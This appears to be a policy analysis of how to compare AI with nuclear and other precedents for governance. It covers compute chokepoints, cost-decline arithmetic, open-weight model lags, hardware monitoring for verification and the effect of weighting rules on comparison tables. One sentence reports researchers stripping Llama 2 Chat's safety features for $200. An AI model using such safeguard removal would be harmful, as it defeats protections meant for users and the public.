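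Matching by institutions gives treaty designers the most useful comparison. In January 1946 the UN set up a commission to study atomic energy, and by June the two leading powers had offered incompatible plans. The UN also has a body to study AI, and the leading powers have taken different approaches. The National Institute for Public Policy contrasts Vice President JD Vance's speech in February 2025, which put AI opportunity ahead of safety, with the Global AI Governance Action Plan that Premier Li Qiang of China announced that July. The likeness is limited because the Soviet Union and the United States were at least negotiating over specific plans. Anyone who counts export controls on advanced chips as an institution might compare AI with 1974 instead, when nuclear exporters formed a group to coordinate their own controls.

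The analyst should choose whichever of these rules fits the mechanism the proposal depends on, even if another rule picks a year that looks more like the present. For example, a proposal for voluntary restraint by researchers should be compared with a year when researchers still controlled the work, and a proposal for inspections with a year when there was something to inspect.

### Whether dates give advocates another free choice

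As AI has advanced, writers seem to have compared it with later periods of nuclear history. Hatz observes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that early studies often examined the 1940s, while more recent ones tend to draw on the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control agreements. She thinks this shift reflects AI's rapid development and warns that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can publish.

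The trend has exceptions. Some early work, from 2016 to 2019, already used ideas from later nuclear strategy, and Emery-Xu and colleagues returned to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in 2024. The shift may also reflect writers moving from asking how people first react to a dangerous technology to asking how they might write a treaty. But even if AI's development explains only part of the shift, policymakers should re-examine a comparison made for the AI of 2021 before using it in a policy for 2026.

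A sceptic can object that adding dates makes comparison tables easier to manipulate. Somebody can cite 1946 to argue that international control is hopeless, or 1968 to argue that it works. More columns also mean more accidental matches. Suppose every precedent's answers to four yes-or-no questions are random. With six precedents, the chance that at least one matches AI on all four is about 32 per cent. Rating each precedent at four dates gives 24 columns and raises that chance to about 79 per cent. The real increase would be smaller, because a technology's scores in one decade usually resemble its scores in the next.

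A table with a single nuclear column also depends on the choice of date. Its maker has already chosen one date or mixed several, and readers can't see how another choice would change the result. When the table includes all the dates, an advocate who cites 1968 has to explain why 1946 turned out differently and whether whatever made the difference is also present for AI. Boudreaux attributes the difference to mutual vulnerability, and we can check whether that exists between today's AI powers.

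This reply works only if the table's maker reports every date and doesn't just search them for the closest match. It would help to choose the dates and the matching rule before filling in any scores, and to state which conclusions hold in every year.

Scoring one precedent at several dates also provides evidence that six separate precedents cannot. Rockets in 1964 and 1972 have most of their physics in common, unlike uranium and aircraft, so if an agreement fails at one date and succeeds at the other, there are far fewer possible causes. Politics is still one of them. The talks of 1979 are especially useful here because the same governments agreed on missiles but not on space weapons.

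## Whether chips will remain a chokepoint

AI's scores also change over time, and the nuclear comparison depends most on AI's score for chokepoints. On Vermeer's four traits, AI matches nuclear technology exactly only if barriers to entry are high and governments can control a physical asset. Both conditions currently depend on compute, because leading developers need huge numbers of specialised chips that very few firms can make. If developers no longer needed those chips, AI would still resemble nuclear technology in its danger and its mix of military and civilian uses, but in little else that a regulator could use.

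### Why chips score well

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than any other input to an AI model because compute has four useful properties.

Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and occupies a large industrial building. Only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Unlike a research paper, which anyone can download and pass on, the same computing power can't be used by two people at once.

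Inspectors can count chips and calculate how many operations they perform per second, so lawmakers can write numerical thresholds for compute into rules. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Few firms control the supply of chips. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and relies on lithography machines that only ASML produces.

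Sastry and colleagues rated compute on these properties alongside the other inputs to AI and the finished model:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

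Compute is the only column with four high scores. The trained model scores high only on concentrated supply, and it loses that high score if the developer publishes the model.

Controls on AI chips could also leave most people unaffected, because they need not cover phones or laptops. In 2022, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

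### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Sastry and colleagues compare making chips and training models with mining and enriching uranium. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both yield products with peaceful and harmful uses. Chip production is more concentrated. Some of its steps have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59.

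The nuclear analogy fits less well in its details. A chip does the processing, so it corresponds to a centrifuge, and the trained model corresponds to the enriched uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so many nuclear inspection methods would not work on them. Nuclear history also has no parallel to publishing a model's weights, which lets others skip the training run, the step that chip controls are best at catching.

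The compute needed for a given AI capability also falls every year, so a chokepoint score for chips starts to go out of date immediately. A score for uranium can stay accurate for decades because physics largely determines how much uranium a bomb needs, which lets the IAEA keep its "significant quantity" fixed.

### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Part of the fall comes from better hardware and part from better algorithms. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy in AI chips doubled about every two years, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In image recognition, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Hardware improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year and algorithms by about 2.5, and because these gains multiply, the same result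 became about 3.6 times cheaper each year.

A simple formula describes the effect over several years:

Cost after t years = starting cost ÷ f^t

Here f, the yearly improvement factor, is how many times cheaper the same capability becomes in a year. Suppose the starting cost is $100 million, about what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train in 2023, and f is three, an illustrative value. The cost then falls by a factor of 27 after three years, to about $3.7 million, and by a factor of 243 after five, to about $0.4 million. A project that only a few companies could afford at the start is affordable for a start-up after three years and for a university department after five.

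Past cases suggest it is reasonable to assume that training costs fall by a factor of three a year. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which is a fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of the price, a factor of about 3.2 a year.

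Newer estimates are higher and much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviews the evidence and guesses that better algorithms and training data cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Two of the studies he reviews have central estimates of 3, with ranges of 1.5 to 64 and 2 to 40. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, is at the high end. Ho lists its overall guess as 20, with a range of 2 to 200.

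These factors give very different prices for the same $100 million capability:

| Yearly factor | Where it comes from | Cost after three years | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | $12.5 million | $3.1 million |
| 3 | The illustration above | $3.7 million | $0.4 million |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| 20 | MIRI's overall guess | $12,500 | $31 |
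| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's range | $800 | 32 cents |

Except for the illustrative three, the factors leave out cheaper hardware, which would divide the three-year costs by a further 2.8 or so.

The bottom row is absurd as a forecast, and it shows the danger of assuming that a very high rate will last for five years. Researchers have little data because companies seldom disclose how much compute they used. Ho points out that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, which had come out a month earlier, with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that efficiency improves 244 million times a year.

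The estimates also tend to count only the compute that went into the final model. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its compute budget. But distillation requires that someone has already trained the large model, so limits on the largest training runs could slow the followers as well as the leaders.

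### Capability that training compute doesn't measure

A model can also solve harder problems if it spends longer on them, so developers can add capabilities without a new training run. For this reason, Daley does not expect training compute to remain a good proxy for capability. This weakens any rule that counts only training operations more than it weakens chips as a chokepoint, because running a model takes chips too.

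How much chips matter as a chokepoint depends on the user. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about three. Someone who needs a few answers can rent the necessary chips cheaply. A company that serves millions of people, or a state that wants thousands of AI agents working at once, still needs a data centre.

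Some dangerous capabilities may not require many chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth as much compute as GPT-4. A 2023 US executive order accordingly required companies to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

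Developers may also learn to divide a training run efficiently among several data centres, so that each site can be smaller and harder to tell apart from ordinary ones. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered training on large numbers of scattered consumer chips technically infeasible, but knew of no basic reason it would stay that way. Even if it became feasible, training a leading model would take enormous resources in total.

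Publishing a model's weights has the most abrupt effect, because it cuts everyone else's training cost from $100 million to nothing in a day, however fast training costs fall each year. Users can then alter the model cheaply. For example, researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip.

### Why the frontier may stay concentrated

Pilz and colleagues argue that greater efficiency doesn't mean chips will soon stop mattering, because it has two effects. An "access effect" lets more people reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect" lets everyone, including the developers who already lead, get more from the same budget.

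Suppose three developers spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million on training, and efficiency improves threefold a year. The $10 million developer reaches the leader's present level after about 2.1 years, and the $1 million developer after about 4.2 years. By those dates, the leader's $100 million buys 10 times and 100 times as much effective computing power as it does today, so each follower is still behind by the same ratio.

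The leaders have also raised their spending. OpenAI's rose from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in three years. The leaders now publish less about their methods, so rivals get some improvements late. Some improvements also favour whoever has the most chips. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern network design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a very small training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Both runs were tiny compared with commercial ones, so the pattern may not hold at commercial scale.

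The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and a bigger budget now improves accuracy very little. Similarly, a model good enough to help somebody design a pathogen can still do so when a better model exists elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers could use their better models for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where attackers may have a lasting advantage.

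A concentrated frontier helps negotiators limit a race between great powers, because few developers can take part. It is much less useful to a government trying to keep a particular skill away from criminals.

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the claim that the frontier stays concentrated. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up. These developers might invent better methods or copy other people's, but the leaders can do both too. Training on the leaders' outputs favours the followers, and probably cuts the compute they need several-fold, but by less than tenfold. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

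That lag gives a rough check on the formula. With a tenfold gap in compute and a yearly factor of three, followers would need about two years to catch up with a given model. If distillation reduced the effective gap to threefold, they would still need a year. With that smaller gap and a yearly factor of 10, they would need about six months, which is close to the average lag for Chinese models. The calculation ignores growth in spending and differences in skill, so it can't establish the factor's value, but it suggests that three is too low for developers who can learn from the leaders.

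### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models, whose weights are published, provide a more direct measure of how fast capability spreads. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the lag for each major open-weight model as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public.

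Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Earlier releases, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130, were also roughly two to six months behind, so the lag has no steady trend.

The lag also changes between releases. On 3 December no open model had yet beaten Kimi, and its lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 more days had passed. A table that records the lag in the week of a big release will make chips look like a weaker chokepoint than one that records it a month later.

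Researchers who use other tests get other lags. The next table adds findings from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and from *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks:

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, major releases since 2024 | Roughly 2 to 6 months at release | Raschka |
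| General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cyber skills, model of June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

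The lag is longer on private questions than on public ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private lag may be closer to the difference users would notice. Cyber skills, which worry governments more than most other skills, also seem to spread a little more slowly than general ability. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that the open-weight GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

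All these lags are between models that the public can use. Companies may have had equally good models in private for months before releasing them, so open models probably trail the best existing systems by more than the table shows.

The evidence fits Pilz and colleagues' account well, since older capabilities keep spreading as the frontier advances. But it doesn't show that training has become cheap. Amazon, which chose to give Ergo's weights away, is one of the world's largest owners of data centres. Open-weight models appear quickly because a few companies with plenty of chips decide to publish them, and those decisions can change. Meta, once the best-known advocate of open models, has moved towards closed ones, while China's Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1's release. If the few companies behind the leading open models stopped publishing, the lag could grow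 suddenly, though one determined publisher anywhere would be enough to keep it short.

American export controls on advanced chips, in force since October 2022, are the closest thing to a real test of the chokepoint. The Chinese company Moonshot got within 64 days of the public frontier despite the controls, but Chinese companies might have led without them. As with pollution treaties, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American data centres are growing quickly and Chinese chip production is behind, but it considers the longer run much harder to predict.

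Chips also become a weaker chokepoint for running models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with the performance of frontier models within a year. After that, a person can run a single copy without anything a data centre regulator could withhold.

### What monitoring can verify now

A chokepoint helps a regulator only if somebody can check how people use the chips. Ansari rates 20 hardware-level methods by how ready they are, and these five cover the main possibilities:

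| Readiness in 2026 | Method | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud providers' billing and usage records | How many chips a customer used and for how long |
| Usable now, where the operator cooperates | Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job is probably AI training |
| Usable now, for rough estimates | Monitoring of electricity use | Whether a site is running a very large computing load |
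| Needs engineering work | Identity checks on large customers, shared among providers | Who is behind a large order |
| Needs new hardware | Tamper-resistant meters on chips | How many operations each chip has performed |

The classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. If training runs are rare, though, most of the jobs they flag can be something else. Suppose 100 of 10,000 computing jobs are training runs, and the classifiers are right about 95 per cent of each kind. They will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one flag in six will be correct. A regulator could use the flags to decide where to ask questions, but not to prove a violation.

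Electricity use is a less specific sign, because climate simulations also run for long periods at high power. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. The European and American rules and the voluntary British system have all relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical way to check the figures.

Meters would fill that gap. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to convince a suspicious foreign government. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop proper meters, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. If work began in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. If costs fall by a factor of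 three each year, a capability that cost $100 million at the start would cost about $240,000 by the earlier date and $15,000 by the later one.

Meters would therefore come too late to contain today's AI capabilities. They could still help enforce limits on the most advanced models of the 2030s if training those models still takes large clusters and few firms still make the chips. Ansari warns that more firms may be making the chips by about the time the meters are ready. With better meters, a rival might also learn more than a government can safely reveal, which is the danger Daley sees in monitoring generally.

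Legal thresholds have a related problem, because a single compute limit cannot both rise to cover only the most advanced models and fall to keep covering a fixed capability. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, which makes sense if the aim is to cover only those models, since leading developers use more compute every year. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* raises the concern that better algorithms will let developers reach a dangerous level with less compute, and proposes resetting the limit whenever tests show that a model has matched earlier performance using less of it. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^23 in three years.

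### Scoring chips by date and capability level

A comparison table has the same difficulty if it gives AI one score for chokepoints. The ratings below are rough judgements for December 2026, and they divide AI by how long ago the public frontier reached a given level:

| Capability level | Control through training chips | Control through the chips that run models |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond today's frontier | Strong: only a few developers have large enough clusters | Strong while developers keep the weights private |
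| Reached three to ten months ago | Weak: comparable weights are often public | Medium: the largest open models need data-centre chips |
| Reached more than a year ago | Weak | Weak: a consumer graphics card may be enough |

AI looks like uranium only in the top row. An advocate of an IAEA for AI can fairly use that row to argue for limits on the next generation of models. Someone who wants to keep the cyber skills of early-2026 models away from criminals has to use the lower rows, where AI is closer to encryption. That difference may be enough to change which precedent a table favours.

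Models also move down the table over time. One that belongs in the top row today could reach the middle row by the spring of 2027 and the bottom row about a year from now. A score of "high" for chokepoints therefore needs to be labeled with the date of the rating and the level of capability it covers. Readers can check a claim such as "high for training models beyond the frontier of December 2026" and correct it a year later.

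## How weights and adding-up rules change the winner

Two people can agree on every score in a comparison table, and on the date and level of AI capability it covers, and still disagree about which precedent is closest to AI. This can happen if they weight the dimensions differently or combine the scores by different rules.

The next table uses made-up scores from 0 to 4 to show the arithmetic. They are not judgements about the technologies. Types of harm can't be ranked, so the last column rates the largest plausible harm instead.

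| Case | Verifiability | Chokepoint | Private control | Pace | Diffusion | Largest plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nuclear | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Climate | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Aviation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Biotechnology | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Internet | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Finance | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A simple way to compare a precedent with AI is to take the gap between their scores on each dimension, multiply each gap by that dimension's weight, and add up the results:

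Distance from AI = sum of (weight × gap)

The precedent with the smallest distance wins. Nuclear technology has gaps of 1, 1, 4, 3, 3 and 0, so if every weight is 1, its distance is 12. The next table repeats the calculation with four sets of weights:

| Weights | Nuclear | Climate | Aviation | Biotechnology | Internet | Finance | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six dimensions equal | 12 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 | Finance |
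| Only verifiability, chokepoint and harm | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 | Nuclear |
| Only private control, pace and diffusion | 10 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Internet |
| All six, with harm counted three times | 12 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 12 | 9 | Biotechnology |

Four reasonable-looking sets of weights produce four different winners from the same scores. Aviation can also come out closest to AI if only the chokepoint counts, and so can climate if diffusion counts twice as much as harm and nothing else counts.

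Changing the weights can change the winner because, in any pair of precedents, each is closer to AI than the other on at least one dimension. A precedent that was at least as close as another on every dimension could never lose to it, whatever the weights.

### How much weight it takes to change the winner

Leaving out half the dimensions is a drastic change, but a much smaller one is enough to unseat finance. Let h be harm's share of the total weight, and let the other five dimensions share the rest equally, so that each gets (1 − h) ÷ 5. On those five dimensions, biotechnology's gaps add up to 6 and finance's to 3. On harm, biotechnology has no gap and finance has a gap of 2. Their distances are therefore:

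Biotechnology = 6 × (1 − h) ÷ 5

Finance = 3 × (1 − h) ÷ 5 + 2h

Finance and biotechnology tie when 3 × (1 − h) ÷ 5 = 2h, which gives 3 − 3h = 10h, or h = 3/13. Biotechnology therefore overtakes finance once harm has more than about 23 per cent of the weight, compared with 17 per cent when all six dimensions count equally. Raising harm's weight from 20 to 25 per cent would change which of the two ranks higher, and few people could say with confidence which weight is right.

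A table's maker can cross that line without meaning to change any weights. Suppose they split harm into three rankable attributes, and each new row has the same gaps as the original. Harm then counts three times, and biotechnology wins. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that equal weights for rows can mean unequal weights for the subjects those rows describe.

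Asking experts for the weights doesn't remove the problem. In one method the handbook describes, each expert divides 100 points among the dimensions, and the analyst averages the answers. Suppose an arms inspector divides the points equally among verifiability, chokepoint and harm, and an economist divides them equally among private control, pace and diffusion. Nuclear technology wins under the inspector's weights, and the internet wins under the economist's. Averaging the two gives all six dimensions equal weight, so finance wins, although neither expert would have chosen it. Finance may be a fair compromise, since it comes second or joint second under both experts' weights, but a reader who saw only the average would not learn that the experts disagreed.

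### What a weight means

In a weighted sum, weights determine how much of a gap on one dimension can be offset by a smaller gap on another, though people usually think of them as measures of importance. With equal weights, one point less distance on pace cancels one extra point on chokepoints. This is called compensation, and it explains why the internet can tie for second place when all six dimensions are counted. Its gap on harm is 3, which no other precedent in the table exceeds, but it has the same scores as AI on private control, pace and diffusion.

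Whether that exchange makes sense depends on the proposal. Someone who wants to know how quickly rules will need updating may accept a precedent with less similar harms if its pace of change is more similar. But if the proposal is about inspections, a similar pace can't make up for having nothing to inspect.

The British government's guidance on choosing among policy options, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in 2024, also rejects weights based on importance alone. It gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety is important, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, it will not help the family choose and should get a low weight. The guidance recommends "swing weighting" instead. Participants first score the best option on each criterion at 100 and the worst at 0. They then give a weight of 100 to the criterion whose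 swing from worst to best matters most and set the other weights in proportion, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50.

In the invented table, the gaps on private control range from 0 to 4, while those on verifiability range only from 0 to 2. With every weight at 1, private control can therefore separate two precedents by twice as many points. An analyst who wants both dimensions to have the same influence can divide each gap by the largest gap on that dimension. Finance still wins after this change, with the lowest total, 1.8. Biotechnology and the internet, which were tied, now total about 2.4 and 2.5, and nuclear technology is last with 4.

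### When a losing precedent changes the order

Because of this rescaling, removing one precedent from the table can change the order of the others, even though their scores stay the same. Suppose someone removes nuclear technology because it came last. The largest gap on private control then falls from 4 to 1, and the largest on diffusion falls from 3 to 2, so the remaining gaps on those two dimensions count for more. Biotechnology's distance rises to 3.3 while the internet's stays at 2.5, so the internet is now second and biotechnology third.

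Removing one option from a comparison can change the order of the rest, including which one wins. Analysts call this rank reversal. The OECD handbook gives an example in which seven indicators rank four countries. On each indicator, a country gets three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Countries A, B, C and D total 13, 12, 11 and 6. If the analyst drops D and awards two points for first place and one for second, C wins with 8, B gets 7 and A gets 6.

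Adding or removing a precedent can therefore change the result even if that precedent has no chance of winning. Adding medicine, for example, could change how the usual six compare. The plain sum of gaps avoids this problem because each precedent's distance depends only on its own scores and AI's. Proper swing weighting also avoids it, provided the participants set the weights again whenever the list changes. If nuclear technology were removed, they would notice that the remaining precedents hardly differ on private control and would give that criterion less weight.

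### Vetoes and geometric means

A veto prevents strengths from making up for weaknesses. British departments use one early on, when they rate options red, amber or green against the factors a policy needs to succeed and drop any option with a red rating. A similar rule for AI might exclude every precedent more than one point away from AI on harm. That would remove aviation, the internet and finance, and biotechnology would win with 6, even though all six dimensions would still count equally.

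A veto is easy to explain, but it can let one score decide the winner. Finance has a 2 for harm, but a rater who remembered how badly the worst banking crises hurt people might give it a 3. Finance would then pass the veto and win with a distance of 4.

The geometric mean is a milder way to penalise a serious weakness. The analyst multiplies the scores together and takes the root that matches their number, such as the sixth root for six scores. The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with another that scores 6 on all four measures. Both have an ordinary average of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only 2.14, while the second's is still 6. A one-point gain also counts for more when the score is low. Raising one of the first country's 1s to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19 per cent, while raising one of the second country's 6s to 7 adds only 4 per cent.

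To use this method on the invented table, an analyst can turn each gap into a likeness score by subtracting it from 4:

| Precedent | Likeness scores | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4, 3, 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Biotechnology | 3, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.00 | 2.94 |
| Internet | 3, 2, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.00 | 2.70 |
| Climate | 3, 2, 3, 1, 4, 3 | 2.67 | 2.45 |
| Aviation | 2, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2.33 | 2.14 |
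| Nuclear | 3, 3, 0, 1, 1, 4 | 2.00 | 0 |

Finance wins either way, but the internet's score of 1 for harm puts it behind biotechnology. Nuclear technology scores zero overall because its complete mismatch on private control counts as zero, and multiplying by that cancels its other scores. This result depends partly on the scale. If likeness ran from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, nuclear technology would score 2.6, although it would still be last.

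Multiplication suits dimensions that depend on one another, as inspection and enforcement do. There is less reason to multiply pace by private control.

### Counting the same thing twice

If two rows describe the same underlying fact, that fact counts twice. In the invented table, the precedents' scores for private control have a correlation of 0.79 with their scores for diffusion and 0.71 with their scores for pace. This is plausible, since companies try to sell their products widely and improve them quickly, while a government that owns a secret weapon does neither. Nuclear technology loses 10 of its 12 points on these three dimensions, and state ownership may be the main reason for all three gaps.

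An analyst who accepted that explanation could average the three gaps into one row. Finance would still win with 3.7, followed closely by biotechnology with 4, but nuclear technology would move from last place to joint third with climate, at 5.3. A critic who dismisses the nuclear precedent because it "fails on most dimensions" may have counted one large difference three times.

Correlation alone can't show whether two criteria should be counted separately, especially with only six cases. The OECD handbook describes an index of how ready European businesses were to trade online. In 2003, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet the two could reasonably count as different stages of adoption. Pace and diffusion should similarly stay separate in the invented table, because greenhouse gases come from everywhere but climate change develops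 slowly.

Correlated rows also make it hard for a table's maker to give each dimension its intended influence. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli's *Ratings and Rankings* (2013) compared the importance that the developers of several indices claimed for each component with its actual influence on the results. In most cases, no choice of weights could achieve the stated importance, because the components were correlated. So when a maker says that harm "counts for a quarter", that may be true of its weight but not of its influence on the result.

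### Equal weights as a default

Evidence supports using equal weights when nobody can justify a particular set. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) tested several ways to predict how highly the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate its graduate students. The predictors were test scores, earlier grades and how selective each student's previous college was. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, though only 23 of the 111 students could be included in that comparison. Weights estimated statistically from part of the data reached 0.38 when applied to the rest, and equal weights reached 0.48.

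Dawes says that experts are good at choosing what to look at but poor at combining it. In another study he cites, doctors recorded several features of tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model using the doctors' own observations did. This is a good argument for comparison tables in general. An expert who has filled in each row carefully may still go wrong by judging from a general impression that AI is "most like" aviation.

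The same research shows that the usual precedents are too few to calculate the right weights. According to Dawes, statistical weights tend to beat equal ones only when there are 15 or 20 cases for every predictor. A table with six dimensions would therefore need 90 to 120 precedents with known outcomes, but the usual table compares only six precedents.

But Dawes supports equal weights only under conditions that comparison tables may not meet. The predictors must be good, and someone must know whether each one counts for or against the outcome. Higher grades plainly count in an applicant's favour, but it is much less clear that a precedent's institutions will work better for AI because the precedent changed as fast as AI does. Dawes also allows equal weights where nobody can measure the outcome, as when a university wants students who will have fulfilling careers decades later. Even then,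 the university needs some reason to think that each predictor predicts that outcome in the expected direction.

The Oregon study also measured how well a formula ordered a large group of students. Small changes in weights rarely reorder a large group much, but they can easily change which of two close candidates comes first. In the invented table, finance leads biotechnology and the internet by one point. If any one of finance's six scores were a point further from AI's, the three would tie.

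The effect of equal weights also depends on how the table is divided into rows. Adding, splitting or merging rows changes how much each consideration counts, and Watanabe's theorem implies that logic alone can't pick out the correct list of rows.

### When AI's own scores change

Weights are not the only moving part. AI may also lose points on chokepoints as training becomes cheaper, and on verifiability if smaller data centres become harder to tell apart from ordinary ones. Suppose both of its scores fall to 1. On verifiability, chokepoint and harm, the three dimensions that made nuclear technology the winner, the distances are now:

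| Precedent | AI scores 2 and 3 | AI scores 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 2 | 5 |
| Climate | 4 | 3 |
| Aviation | 5 | 8 |
| Biotechnology | 3 | 0 |
| Internet | 6 | 3 |
| Finance | 3 | 4 |

Biotechnology wins with a perfect match, and nuclear technology drops from first place to fifth. Nuclear technology would lose first place even if AI's chokepoint score fell by only one point, to 2. It would then have a distance of 3, while biotechnology and finance would tie for first with 2.

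With all six dimensions and the lower scores, biotechnology and the internet tie for first at 3 each, and finance falls to third with 6. So an official who has prepared for changes in the weights would still need to ask how long AI's scores will last.

Unlike the other winners, biotechnology can't be dislodged by changing the weights on the three dimensions where it scores perfectly, because any weight multiplied by a gap of zero is zero. But a policymaker can't tell from this result whether to copy the 1976 laboratory guidelines or the ban on biological weapons, because the two share a column here.

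### How statisticians test a ranking

Governments and international bodies publish many rankings of countries that combine different measures in this way, and statisticians have developed tests for them. The OECD handbook demonstrates the tests on 23 countries from the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight measures such as patents, technology exports and years of schooling.

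Changing only the rule for combining scores can change a country's rank by many places. With equal weights, South Korea ranks fifth by weighted sum, ninth by a method that compares countries in pairs, and sixteenth by geometric mean. Changing only the weights can also change the ranking. South Korea rises from fifth with equal weights to second with weights that experts derived by comparing the measures two at a time, because the experts gave more weight to university enrolment and technology exports. Finland comes first or joint first under all five weighting methods in the handbook.

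Testing choices one at a time can miss the effects of combining them, so Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola proposed in 2005 that analysts vary all the uncertain choices together. A computer builds the index thousands of times. Each time, it picks at random how to put the measures on a common scale, whether to leave one out, how to combine them, which weighting method to use and which of 20 experts to follow. Uncertainty analysis then shows how far each country's rank moves, and sensitivity analysis shows which choices are responsible.

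In the handbook's test, countries moved by almost three places on average from their original ranks. The rule for combining scores explained the most on its own, about 25 per cent of the variation in that average. Leaving out a measure explained 15 per cent, and the weighting method only 4 per cent. About half of the variation came from interactions between choices. Counting those interactions, leaving out a measure mattered about as much as the rule for combining scores, and the weighting method mattered far more than it did on its own.

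The countries at the top and bottom moved less than those in the middle. The ranking became much steadier when the analysts always used a weighted sum and varied only the other choices. The test can therefore show which positions hold up when the method changes, and which choice people need to settle first.

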